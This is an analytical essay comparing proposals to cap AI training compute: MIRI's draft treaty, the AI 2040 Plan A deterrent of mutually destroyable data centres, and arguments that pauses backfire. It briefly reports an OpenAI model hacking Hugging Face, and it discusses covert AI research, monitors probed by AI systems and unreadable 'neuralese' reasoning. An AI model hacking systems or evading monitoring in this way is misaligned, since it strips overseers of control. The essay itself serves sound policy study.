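MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is a detailed attempt to make a cap last. MIRI's researchers expect catastrophe if anyone uses present methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They want a halt that could last for decades. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, relied mainly on banning AI systems above an agreed amount of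 compute. MIRI adds controls on research because, according to its *Summary* (2026), better algorithms and hardware "lower the bar to train a potentially lethal AI" over time.

### What the draft restricts

The draft bans training new models with more than 10^24 FLOP and limits further training of existing models (post-training) to 10^23 FLOP. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anybody can download many of them. MIRI accepts that people will keep using these models, but wants to stop anyone from improving them much.

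Before starting a supervised run (between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP), a developer must show its code and data to the treaty's technical body and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. It may use only techniques on an approved list, and the technical body can pause the run. Below 10^22 FLOP, developers need no permission.

Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. An undeclared cluster of that size, using 8-bit arithmetic at half its peak speed, would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where the supervised range begins, and two years to reach 10^24, where the ban begins.

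The draft also tries to control the three things that grow beneath a cap. To control the stock of chips, it has monitors follow every new AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and a factory they can't monitor has to stop making AI chips. The United States and China, the first members of the treaty's Executive Council, may also limit how many chips the world makes each year. To control chip performance, the draft restricts research into better AI chips and ways of making them. To control algorithmic efficiency, it restricts research that would greatly improve general-purpose AI or greatly reduce the compute needed to train it. It also restricts research into training methods that would work outside monitored facilities.

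The limit on chip production is optional, so the stock of chips could still grow. MIRI admits that this leaves a shorter breakout time than destroying the chips and factories would, since a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. It judged that the benefits of using existing AI were worth the extra risk.

### How long the margin lasts

A limit of 10^24 FLOP was low even in 2025. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had taken about 4×10^24 FLOP, and the largest training runs of the time took about 5×10^26, or 500 times the limit. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties starting at 10^25 FLOP, and California's law at 10^26.

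MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* (2025) explains that MIRI chose these thresholds because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system needs, and it would rather stop too early than too late. The margin is also a buffer against better algorithms, including those that researchers find in the one to two years MIRI allowed for the agreement to take effect. MIRI calls the numbers a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train superintelligence with the methods known at the start, and that 10^22 is too little even with any methods developed illegally afterwards.

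Suppose a dangerous system needs B times as much compute as the limit allows, and algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor r each year. The buffer then lasts

T = ln B / ln r years.

The rate of algorithmic progress is disputed. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates, all of about 3× or 4× per year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds 16× or 60× per year, depending on how one averages the data, and its author expected about 20× for the following year. The table shows how long the buffer lasts at three of these rates.

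| Compute a dangerous system needs at the start | 3× a year | 20× a year | 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP (10 times the limit) | 2.1 years | 9 months | 7 months |
| 5×10^26 FLOP (500 times) | 5.7 years | 2.1 years | 1.5 years |
| 10^28 FLOP (10,000 times) | 8.4 years | 3.1 years | 2.2 years |

The safety margin starts shrinking as soon as the limit is chosen, before the treaty takes effect. If negotiations last two years and efficiency grows twentyfold each year, a 500-fold margin is almost gone when the agreement begins. The negotiators would have to start from a much lower limit than the one in the draft.

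The higher rates measure catch-up, which is how quickly later developers match an existing capability with less compute. Those developers know the capability is possible and can train on the stronger model's outputs. Under a working cap, nobody has built the dangerous system, so nobody can copy it, and the lower rate is probably the better guide to how long the buffer lasts. The higher rates are more relevant to how soon a small developer could match the best models that existed when the agreement began.

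The margin can also shrink without any new training method. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that developers could get around training limits by using more compute to run a model, for example by letting it reason for longer. Ruiloba Portilla (2026) tested this on published benchmark results in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. On a set of hard science questions, models with about a tenth of the training compute could match the score of larger ones, but they needed 1.6 million tokens (fragments of text) instead of about 111,000. In every period studied, longer reasoning stopped helping beyond a certain point. It might therefore make up for a tenfold shortage of training compute, or about two years of progress at the tripling rate, but probably not for a thousandfold one.

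Longer reasoning could be a bigger problem if developers use it to write training data for the next model. Ruiloba Portilla couldn't observe whether they do this, but found that the cost of running a standard set of tests was falling about 73-fold a year, which makes such data much cheaper to produce.

### Why tightening alone is not enough

If research continued freely, the parties could try to keep up by lowering their limits. MIRI points out that if efficiency triples each year, the smallest cluster that inspectors must monitor shrinks by two-thirds each year. The 16-chip limit would fall to a single H100 after two and a half years. An H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so the limit would reach ordinary computers after another one to two years or so. If efficiency grew twentyfold a year, the limit would fall to one chip in eleven months. MIRI doubts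 that anyone could monitor consumer computers and thinks it would be wrong to try.

The case for a lasting cap therefore depends on slowing research. If restrictions reduced the yearly gain from threefold to 1.5-fold, a 500-fold margin would last 15 years instead of 5.7. If they reduced it to 1.2-fold, the margin would last 34 years. Even an imperfectly enforced ban could preserve the agreement for a generation, provided nobody made a sudden breakthrough.

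A compute cap may itself slow research. *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that most of the past decade's gains in pretraining efficiency came from innovations that save more compute at larger scales, and researchers under a cap could not work at those scales.

### The argument over sixteen chips

When MIRI published the draft, one reader objected that the 16-chip limit was too low. The largest training runs had used 5×10^26 FLOP without causing a catastrophe, and the reader calculated that 16 H100s would need 1,981 years to match one. The reader thought a limit that kept frontier models about 50 years away was strict enough, and that this would allow 64 chips even if algorithms improved tenfold.

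One of MIRI's researchers replied that most of the disagreement came from the choice of target, since the draft tries to prevent runs of 10^24 FLOP, not 5×10^26. The researcher also noted that developers now train with 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles an H100's speed and halves the reader's times. Another commenter thought a tenfold improvement was far too little to assume for a 50-year period. At the tripling rate, developers would achieve that improvement in about two years.

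MIRI itself says that clusters of 16 chips probably can't be monitored reliably, and that the parties might still have to lower the limit to eight. Another commenter thought superintelligence might be possible with only 10^20 FLOP, which one H100 can perform in about a day, and argued that a plan shouldn't depend on enforcing a limit that low.

The choice between a limit of 16 chips and one of 64 matters less than it seems to. At the tripling rate, the fourfold difference equals about 15 months of progress. If research restrictions hold the yearly gain to 1.2-fold, it equals more than seven years, but either limit would then last a long time.

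### What each tightening takes away

Whenever the parties lower a limit, they forbid something that used to be legal. A well-funded university laboratory owns about sixteen H100s. Limits of eight and then four would also cover smaller laboratories and companies, and eventually hobbyists. With each reduction, more owners have to register their chips and more might refuse.

MIRI replies that most people would lose little. Owners of small clusters would still own their chips but would move them to a monitored facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Everyone could keep using models that existed before the agreement. The technical body could also exempt work such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even above 10^24 FLOP.

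This is a fair answer for people who only use AI, but it is less reassuring for those who train it. A university group that built its work around runs of 5×10^23 FLOP would have to stop when the limit fell below that. The exemptions also give every developer facing a lower limit a reason to describe its model as medical.

MIRI also can't promise indefinitely that existing models will stay available. The draft assumes that these models are safe to run, and as of August 2025 MIRI thought it wasn't obvious that they could speed up the creation of superintelligence much. Leicht and Singer reported that by 2026, researchers found their models were helping them develop better ones faster. If the parties set a cap at that level or higher, they would have to control what people use the permitted models for. MIRI says that verifying how people use models is much harder than verifying whether someone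 is training a new one, and might become impossible.

### Defining and checking a research ban

The draft restricts training methods that would "dramatically reduce the computational resources" needed for superintelligence. A method that improves efficiency by 5 per cent would not meet that description, but 23 such methods combined would roughly triple efficiency. The draft also allows work on specific applications, although a better way to train a model for drug discovery may also work for a general model.

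MIRI would leave such cases to a division of the treaty's technical body. The division would sort restricted research into "controlled" work, which it would monitor, and "prohibited" work, and would answer researchers' questions about the boundary. The United States has long treated nuclear secrets similarly. Its Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, whoever discovered it, and let officials decide what people could publish. MIRI also cites the American export rules that treated cryptography as a weapon until 1996. That precedent is less encouraging, because strong encryption spread despite the rules.

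MIRI's proposal for checking compliance relies on there being few key researchers. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. American and Chinese officials could interview them, keep track of where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers would get asylum. However, about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge. MIRI expects intelligence agencies to notice a large secret effort, but concedes that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might go undetected. Scher (2025), one of the draft's lead authors, also acknowledges in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that it is hard to distinguish benign from dangerous AI work.

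The approved list of techniques helps to some extent. Someone who discovers a better method can't legally use it in a run above 10^22 FLOP, and inspectors who find an unfamiliar method in such a run have evidence of forbidden research. But early experiments can be much smaller, and nobody supervises them.

A ban would probably do more to stop open research than secret research. MIRI suggests that governments start by restricting publication and funding, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. Without published papers, a secret team would have to discover for itself what thousands of people now publish. The ban would slow such a team less if AI systems could do the research. Interviews with scientists could reveal a secret project, but one that runs AI researchers on hidden chips needs very few scientists. MIRI warns that research restrictions would be harder to verify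 if many people had access to AI that could automate AI research.

### Who lowers the limit

The draft leaves most adjustments to its technical body. If waiting would create a security risk, the director-general can immediately change the FLOP limits, the cluster size that requires monitoring and the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and either the United States or China can veto it.

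MIRI regards the need for consensus as protection against pressure to loosen the agreement, but it also makes tightening difficult. A fixed compute limit allows more capable AI as algorithms improve, so a government that wants a looser cap only needs to block each tightening revision.

The technical body may also struggle to see how far algorithms have advanced. It would test models from declared training runs and revise the thresholds if the models became more capable. But those runs are allowed to use only approved techniques, so if a secret team found a method ten times as efficient, the declared models would look the same as before. The tests would detect gains from better training data and new ways of prompting old models, but the body would depend on informants and intelligence agencies to detect the progress that worries MIRI most.

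Renegotiation is even slower. The draft calls for a review conference every three years. By then, the limits would be out of date by a factor of 27 at the tripling rate, or 8,000 at the twentyfold rate. MIRI says the interval may need to be shorter. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a conference every five years, and its members have never amended it.

The parties could instead write scheduled reductions into the agreement, as governments did for ozone-depleting chemicals under the Montreal Protocol, but the draft has none. If the training limit fell threefold every year unless both governments voted to stop it, the side that wanted a looser cap would have to win the other's agreement. Starting at 10^24 FLOP, the limit would reach 10^22 after a little over four years.

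A schedule depends on a forecast of the rate of progress, though, and the error from a wrong forecast compounds. If the limit falls threefold a year while efficiency grows twentyfold, the limit is about 300 times too loose after three years. If it instead falls twentyfold a year while efficiency grows threefold, it is about 300 times too strict by then and bans runs that one H100 could finish in a little over a day.

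The best arrangement is probably a modest schedule for tightening the cap, with a technical body that can tighten it faster in an emergency. This would keep the cap from weakening if the parties failed to act, without making the whole agreement depend on a forecast. However, governments would know when they signed that the limit was going to fall, and might insist on a higher starting limit in return.

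### Whether a fixed term fits a weakening cap

MIRI's agreement would have no end date. Its suggested conditions for lifting the restrictions include years of success in making AI reliably pursue the goals people give it, strong controls on misuse, and a single AI project under global monitoring. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but during that time it would have to give up its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable.

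Finke recommends a fixed term of five years. The organisation that writes the conditions for raising the compute limit would have to make them cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions by the end of the term, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it expire.

Finke compares possible conditions by how well they track the real danger, how easily everyone can tell they have been met, how much freedom they leave to governments, and whether earlier treaties have used them. A fixed date tracks danger badly, because AI may be no safer in year five than in year one. Progress in safety research tracks danger much better but is harder to measure. Finke cites a case in which developers paid people to spend a total of 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases.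 When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

A fixed term has one advantage for a cap that weakens over time. If the term is shorter than the life of the buffer, the agreement ends, or the parties revise it, while the cap still works. With a 500-fold margin and efficiency tripling every year, a five-year term is just short enough, but the two-year extension would continue after the cap stops working.

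However, Finke accepts that AI would keep improving under the compute limit throughout the term. At the tripling rate, the largest legal run after five years would achieve as much as a run 243 times larger would have achieved at the start. Developers would therefore have more capable AI while the organisation was still debating whether to allow it. To prevent this, the parties would need to tighten the limit during the term.

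An approaching end date also makes tightening harder. A government asked in year four to shut down another group of laboratories could reasonably prefer to wait a year for the cap to end. Governments have more reason to accept a lower limit under MIRI's open-ended agreement, because the limit protects an arrangement meant to continue.

If the parties still want a fixed term, they should base its length on how long they expect the margin to last. With a 500-fold margin and efficiency growing twentyfold a year, the margin would run out early in the third year, when Finke's organisation would still have almost three years to agree on its conditions.

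## The view that growth is acceptable if it can be reversed

MIRI wants to stop chips and algorithms from improving while a cap is in force. Plan A, the proposal in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), would let the world's computing power grow about ten-thousandfold in a decade, so long as the United States and China can each destroy most of what the other has added. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. *AI 2040* presents the plan as a year-by-year story in which a deal between the two governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Lawfare, by August 2026 Kokotajlo put the chance that governments will follow Plan A at 18 per cent.

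### A ceiling that rises

*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a deal between two countries in which each declares its chips and nobody starts a new training run during a long negotiation. Training then resumes under a ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same time and rate, according to Astral Codex Ten. Today's AI companies would still build AI, and people everywhere could use it. The ceiling stops rising in 2035, when AI matches the top human experts, and stays there until about 2040 while the permitted systems work on making more capable ones safe.

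A cap that rises over time lets both countries close part of the overhang without breaking the agreement. Anyone who breaks it in 2034 then has to get ahead of rivals whose AI is much better than it was in 2030. Because both countries advance together, neither falls behind the other by complying.

However, the five-year pause brings back the original problem, because the ceiling is fixed again while chips keep accumulating. Both sides also now have systems close to the dangerous ones. The AI Futures Project estimates that, without a deal, only two months would separate AI that outperforms top experts from superintelligence.

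### Publishing the research

All new research and training would take place in data centres where inspectors from several countries log and publish what happens. Data centres that only serve customers would stay private. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that limiting the bandwidth between their chips could make these centres extremely inefficient for training.

Publication should make cheating less rewarding. A country can't build up a secret lead through legal research, because its rivals read everything it finds. Companies also have less reason to look for better algorithms if they must share them with competitors immediately. The AI Futures Project wants this second effect, since it would rather have AI improve through more compute than through better methods. Inspectors can count chips and governments can destroy them, but governments can't undo the discovery of a better method.

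Some readers doubted that publication would discourage research much. A company that finds a better method still gets to use it first, and many researchers like to publish. Romeo Dean, one of the plan's authors, has since accepted that the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come mostly from regulators.

The plan doesn't extend this openness to the most capable trained models. It advises against releasing their weights, the numbers that make up a model, because a covert project could start from them.

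### Limits on growth

In the scenario, every new chip goes to a monitored data centre. The world's stock of computing power grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, then between 1.3-fold and twofold a year until 2040. Kokotajlo expects the economy to grow so fast that governments would want to limit its growth, perhaps to one doubling a year.

They would have a security reason to do so. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an American economy that grows by 150 per cent a year while China's grows by 100 per cent. After ten years, the ratio of the American economy to China's would have increased about ninefold, and the United States could crush China without breaking any rule about AI. The plan would therefore confine AI-driven industry to special economic zones that all parties monitor.

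These limits slow the growth in what a defector could gain, but they don't stop it. By 2040 a defector would still have far more chips to work with than in 2030, unless somebody took them away.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

The plan relies on "mutually assured compute destruction", which would let the United States and China use kill switches to disable each other's new data centres if the deal collapses. According to Forethought, each country's chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the other country to keep running.

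The plan has a cruder backup in case the electronics fail. The United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia, where Chinese forces could easily reach them, and China builds its own in Canada. If the deal dissolved, each country would expect the other to seize its data centres and would destroy its own first. The host countries would get money, jobs and a share in the new AI economy. One reader objected that Mongolia has far too little electricity for this, and the authors replied that power stations could be built alongside the data centres.

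The threat covers only what the countries have added under the deal. Each keeps roughly the computing power it had at the start, so a collapse in 2038 should return the world to something like 2030. Thomas Larsen, another author, told Reserve's podcast *Buying Into the Singularity* that the authors want a failed deal to leave the world "at least as good as the status quo".

If this worked, the growth of compute would no longer make cheating more attractive. In the earlier condition for defection, p > L/(V + L), the prize V would stay near its 2030 value because the added chips would be gone before the cheater could use them. The penalty L would increase every year, since the cheater would also lose a growing part of its economy. A party would then need a higher chance of success to justify cheating in 2038 than in 2031, whereas under an ordinary cap the required chance falls over time.

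But almost all of the compute has to be destroyed. If compute grows ten-thousandfold from 2030 to 2040, returning to the 2030 level means destroying 99.99 per cent of it. If 1 per cent survives, the world still has a hundred times as much as it had in 2030.

Kokotajlo describes the arrangement as a fail-safe and says Plan A could go ahead without it, at greater risk. He also thinks frightened governments might fire missiles at each other's data centres anyway if the deal collapsed. Making the data centres easy to disable would at least give those governments a way to disable them that is less likely to start a world war.

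### How much faster a breakdown would be

Forethought's "dry tinder" criticism, by Tom Davidson, is about how fast an intelligence explosion would be if the deterrent failed, given all the hardware added under the deal.

Davidson takes the growth of compute from the plan's supplement. The rate there is 0.7 orders of magnitude a year from 2030 to 2033, which multiplies compute by 126 in the three years to the start of 2033. Davidson rounds this to 100. One more year at that rate, followed by six at 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, multiplies compute by about 80, which he also rounds to 100. The two roundings nearly cancel, and compute grows by a factor of almost exactly 10,000 by 2040.

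The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. A hundredfold increase therefore makes it 5² = 25 times faster, and a ten-thousandfold increase makes it 5⁴ = 625 times faster, which Davidson gives as about 600. The result for 2040 is sensitive to the growth rate after 2033. The explosion would be about 240 times faster at the bottom of the supplement's range for that rate and about 1,600 times faster at the top.

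Kokotajlo gave Lawfare a lower guess, that ten times the compute makes research about three times faster. This is close to the assumption in Gan's model. The table shows both estimates for an explosion that would have lasted a year with 2030 chips.

| Start of year | Compute relative to 2030 | Duration if tenfold compute means 5× faster | Duration if it means 3× faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 year | 1 year |
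| 2033 | 100 | 15 days | 41 days |
| 2035 | 1,000 | 3 days | 2 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 | 14 hours | 4.5 days |

If the lower guess is right, a timely response is much more feasible, but one that takes a week would still come too late in 2040.

These figures are for all the world's chips. Davidson reports that under the plan, the American share would fall from 80 per cent before the deal to 35 per cent in 2040, while China's would rise from 8 per cent to 20. America's stock would therefore grow about 4,400-fold and China's 25,000-fold. At the fivefold estimate, an American breakout in 2040 would be about 350 times faster than one in 2030, and a Chinese breakout about 1,200 times faster.

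These speeds may be too high. Nobody has tested the relation between compute and research speed over a ten-thousandfold range, and some steps, such as the successive updates in a training run, can't all happen at once. Plan A also gets much of its extra capability from larger models, which take more compute to run, so ten thousand times as many chips would support fewer than ten thousand times as many AI researchers. I don't think either point answers the criticism of the plan, since an explosion that takes a month instead of a year would already strain any government.

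As the 2030s go on, more companies and countries have enough chips and good enough software to start a dangerously fast intelligence explosion. If just one of them attempts it in secret, it might have superintelligence within a week, so anyone who fears this has a reason to go first.

How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without a deal. If an intelligence explosion is 99 per cent likely to cause human extinction anyway, making it a hundred times faster can hardly make things worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented any such explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10 per cent, Plan A would create a new danger. Davidson, who is broadly sympathetic to the plan, regards this as a drawback to weigh against its benefits.

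### The algorithms nobody may use

A second overhang is in software. Companies may study new algorithms as long as they publish them, and the countries in the deal then decide which ones are too dangerous to use. The forbidden methods accumulate in public, so a defector could adopt all of them almost at once and gain a large advantage over everyone who obeyed the rules.

Destroying data centres does not undo algorithmic progress. A country that lost every new chip in 2038 would restart from its 2030 hardware with eight more years of published ideas. If those ideas had improved algorithmic efficiency by only 1.3-fold a year, the old chips would do the work of about eight times as many chips in 2030. The world after a collapse would therefore be more dangerous than the one Larsen hopes to restore, even if the deterrent worked perfectly.

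The size of the second overhang depends on how well regulators slow research and whether a sudden leap occurs. A commenter in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* argues that new designs that work far better with little compute have been rare, and sees no reason the plan would make them more common. This is somewhat reassuring about a small group with a brilliant idea, but less relevant to a government that can combine thousands of published improvements.

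### Three doubts about the deterrent

Davidson first questions whether anyone would notice a breach quickly enough. If detection takes several days, the explosion may be over, or the defector may already have copied its new models and methods somewhere safe. It could then lose its data centres and still start the next race well ahead. Monitoring would also have to withstand a country that could set millions of expert-level AI systems to search it for weaknesses. Davidson proposes that AI systems everywhere refuse to help with such a search, but the people who strengthen the monitoring need to study the same weaknesses.

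This view relies on transparency. Inspectors would already be at every research site, and Kokotajlo's own example of a collapse begins openly, when a conflict over Taiwan leads both countries to stop sharing information. Each side would then know that something was wrong without having to prove that the other was cheating. This is a good reply for an open collapse, but it doesn't help if a country keeps the inspectors in place and deceives them.

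The second doubt is whether the destruction would be carried out. A country that planned a breach might also have prepared to defend its data centres or keep them running after a shutdown order. Davidson suggests banning each country's forces from the region where its data centres stand. The plan's backup, which puts those data centres near the rival's army, addresses the same problem. It was easier to rely on when an intelligence explosion would have taken a year. If one takes 14 hours, soldiers would have to arrive the same day. The plan also expects owners to wreck their own machines if they are about to lose them, but an owner who expected to win by the evening would try to hold on to them.

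More countries would make this harder. Suppose Europe catches up and puts some of its data centres within reach of the United States and the rest within reach of China. Neither country could then stop Europe without the other. The United States would have to trust China to do its part, but China could instead agree with Europe to break out together.

Davidson worries most about whether a government would actually destroy a cheating rival's data centres. Nuclear deterrence works because each side expects a strike to bring retaliation. With data centres, the same fear discourages enforcement. If the United States cheats, China may hesitate to destroy American data centres because the United States would then destroy China's.

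Destroying both countries' new data centres also wouldn't help China win the race that followed. Under the 2040 division of chips, China would have a little more than half as much compute as the United States. After the destruction, it would have a tenth as much. The race would be slower, but China would be more likely to lose it.

The rival would have to destroy far more than data centres. A defector that kept its chip factories could soon rebuild the data centres, and one that kept its robots could soon rebuild the factories, so the plan puts both factories and robots in zones that the rival can easily destroy. Davidson concludes that carrying out the threat would mean destroying most of the physical economy. Davidson also points out that Nvidia has already persuaded the American government to remove export controls on its chips; the lobbying against the plan would be far stronger.

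A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows how frightened a government would have to be. Let F be the chance that it loses everything in a fast race, S the chance that it loses everything in the slower race after both sides destroy their new machines, and D the share of what it values that the destruction would cost. Going ahead is better if

(1 − S)(1 − D) > 1 − F.

If S is 30 per cent and D is 20 per cent, the government should act once it estimates that F is above 44 per cent. If D is 50 per cent, that threshold rises to 65 per cent. The threat is easiest to believe early in the deal, when there is little to lose.

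D would probably increase throughout the 2030s. According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review, the scenario has American output growing by a bit over 80 per cent a year from 2033 to 2039, or about 34-fold in six years. Losing nearly all of that growth would still leave people with the living standards of 2033, so D would be far below 97 per cent. But a president who had to order the reversal would be taking away nearly everything voters had gained from the deal. As the penalty grows, it discourages cheating more, but the other side also becomes less willing to impose it.

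Davidson's possible fix is to let highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centres without human approval. This would remove the hesitation, but also the last chance to catch a false alarm. It would also require governments to trust AI with an enormous decision during the years the plan sets aside for learning how to make AI trustworthy.

Kokotajlo agrees that either country would use the kill switches only as a last resort, when people truly feared that the other side was about to get superintelligence and attack. He thinks data centres might come under attack then, whether or not anyone had planned for it. So the plan depends only on a government being afraid, and doesn't require it to be calm and far-sighted. Fear might be enough if the breach were obvious, but if the evidence were uncertain and there were a few days to decide, I expect most governments would wait.

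Larsen concedes in a supplement that the case for building the data centres is conditional. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* reports three conditions, all of which the argument needs: growing quickly brings large benefits, for example because covert projects are a serious threat; the monitoring of data centres is reliable; and the mutual destruction is reliable.

### What the alternatives leave growing

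Other plans would hold back something different, and each leaves its own overhang.

| Approach | What it holds back | What keeps growing |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Algorithms in use | Declared chips, industry, and published but forbidden methods |
| Freeze chips and advance software slowly | The stock of chips | The capability of every chip, including hidden ones |
| Restrict the supply of chips | New chips, and research that needs them | Algorithms, more slowly |
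| Dismantle the chip supply chain | Chips and the means of making them | Knowledge, and the relative weight of any hidden chips |

Davidson leans towards the second approach, at least to begin with. Governments would ban new chips and factories and let AI improve gradually through better software. This would avoid building up a vast stock of hardware that could speed up an explosion, and the parties could pause whenever they needed to.

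The main drawback is that AI that improves through compute is probably safer. Developers with plenty of chips can run very large models that reason in readable text, while a shortage would push them towards smaller models that reason in "neuralese", internal numbers that people can't read. Davidson considers this a serious problem, but notes that somebody will eventually have to learn to make such systems safe, or live with the forbidden methods for good.

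Software also leaks to covert projects, whereas new chips in a monitored data centre don't help them. The authors say this is one of the main reasons they would rather let compute grow. Davidson would reduce the leakage by improving security, favouring algorithms that work only at large scale, and designing legal chips and software together so that the software runs badly on other chips.

The choice therefore depends partly on which kind of cheater one fears more. Hardware growth mostly helps a government that seizes its own declared data centres, and a working deterrent would remove that advantage. Software growth helps everyone, including a small secret team, and no deterrent can undo it.

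Davidson's best argument for starting with software is that the parties could change their minds. If they found that they couldn't make the new systems safe, they could build more chips, although this would take time. If they started with hardware and found that the deterrent didn't work, they would have to destroy data centres and factories that had become hugely valuable. The AI Futures Project could answer that software is even harder to reverse, because governments can't undo a discovery even if they want to. Davidson is right about hardware, since governments may refuse to destroy chips even though they can, and this answer is right about software.

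One contributor to the scenario would rather restrict the supply of chips than try to stop algorithmic progress directly. This version, "Plan A*", would keep many of the original plan's mechanisms. Algorithms would still improve, but more slowly, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. The contributor thinks that in many cases this would gain 15 to 30 years.

Another reader argues for controlling hardware by imagining how a ban on algorithms would work in practice. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a dataset that makes its AI smoother to use, and academics suspect that the model has also become more intelligent. The American regulator has 200 staff and many other complaints to handle. By the time it raises the matter, companies in Europe and the United States have copied the method, and nobody wants a diplomatic crisis over a slightly better product. The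 reader doubts that governments could slow algorithmic progress by more than half with such a ban, and trusts them more to control chips, factories and chipmaking machines.

That reader would go further and have governments dismantle the supply chain. They would destroy many of the existing chips, the factories, and the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and disperse the teams that know how to build them. If the agreement then failed, the reader expects that rebuilding everything and training leading AI again would take 10 to 20 years, which would leave time to negotiate another agreement. Unlike Plan A's deterrent, this approach doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to act during a crisis, because the destruction would already have happened.

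One author replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but would make covert projects more dangerous. Under Plan A, a secret stock of 100,000 chips gives little advantage because the legal stock is so large. In a world that has dismantled its chip industry, the same stock might be enough for a decisive lead, especially if its owners had made their algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient by 2040.

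The reader wasn't persuaded. Chips seem to wear out after about five years, and a covert project couldn't replace them. Spies would probably find the project, and countries that had blown up their own factories would be willing to bomb it. Even a very capable secret AI would have no robot industry to take over, whereas under Plan A one would already exist.

Stopping AI development wouldn't by itself remove the hardware problem. The scenario includes a "shut it all down" option, Plan S, which the authors think would plausibly collapse within a decade or so. Another reader pointed out that their version didn't restrict chip production or research. After several decades of better and cheaper chips, the end of the shutdown could set off a much faster explosion than the one it had prevented. The reader would reduce the number of chips and factories and ban research into more efficient chips, so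 that a country leaving the deal would take as long as possible to return to the level AI had reached before the shutdown.

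## How the argument compares with the claim that pauses backfire

People often confuse the worry about cheating under a cap, which I'll call the defection argument, with the older pause-overhang argument that capabilities jump when a pause ends.

### Why a jump would be dangerous

Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, starts from the premise that researchers make AI safe by watching what a system does, correcting it and looking again. A pause would confine them to models no stronger than GPT-4, the best at the time, which Belrose thought they could already control fairly well. It would return them to the conditions before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when safety researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study and worked mostly on theory. Belrose thinks little of that work has proved useful.

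Hardware would keep improving during a pause, since most proposals of the time did not restrict it. Belrose expected the computing power a dollar buys to double every two and a half years, growing 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. If governments lifted the pause all at once, developers could use the whole gain immediately. Belrose thinks nearly all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI comes from jumps like this. When progress is slow, people can use well-tested AI to check a slightly stronger successor, but after a jump the new system may be far more capable than anything they could check it with.

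Belrose argues that lifting the pause gradually would only partly help, because the hardware available for training would still grow faster during the phase-out than it would have without a pause. Belrose also doubts that politicians would stick to a careful schedule.

*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* (2026) describes how researchers lost much of their optimism after an OpenAI model hacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026. They could not have learned this by studying GPT-4, which supports Belrose's argument that alignment research needs more capable models. But the incident also makes Belrose's confidence that alignment was going well look premature.

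The philosopher Nick Bostrom is also wary of long pauses, but mainly for a different reason. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people now alive, about 170,000 of whom die every day. Suppose they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 by curing disease and ageing but might kill everyone at once, with probability x. Building it immediately lengthens their expected lives if

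(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below about 97 per cent. Waiting is still worthwhile if safety research lowers the risk quickly enough. Bostrom usually finds that the best wait is short, from a few months to a few years, and that it should come late, when researchers can test the actual system. Bostrom's summary is "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Bostrom thinks a pause could go wrong in fourteen ways, including an overhang and cheating under an international agreement. In an extreme case of the overhang, the pause holds until dangerous AI can run on consumer hardware and nobody can govern it. This case seems to belong with the defection argument, since the trouble comes from enforcement failing and not from anyone lifting the pause.

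### Catching up or resuming

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) says that a gap between permitted and achievable capability leads to a jump only if two other conditions hold. The limit must end suddenly or developers must evade it, and developers must then be able to catch up with where they would have been without the limit.

When a pause ends, developers might return immediately to an underlying curve of progress, or they might resume at the old pace, so that a two-year pause delays everything by two years. AI Impacts expects something in between. One way to judge this is to ask how much weaker GPT-4 would have been if somebody had spent the same compute on it in 2018. Developers learn by building, so a training run of 10^28 FLOP goes better if they did one of 10^27 a year earlier. Better AI also brings in money, data and talented staff, so a paused developer would have less of all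 three.

Gan's model of rival countries gives an idea of what a partial catch-up looks like. If everyone stops for d months at the level where AI can automate machine learning engineering, while chip growth keeps doubling potential research speed each year, the climb to AI that surpasses top scientists then takes

T = 12 log₂[1 + (2^1.5 − 1) × 2^(−d/12)] months.

The table applies this formula to pauses of different lengths. The net delay is how much later AI reaches the upper level than it would have without a pause.

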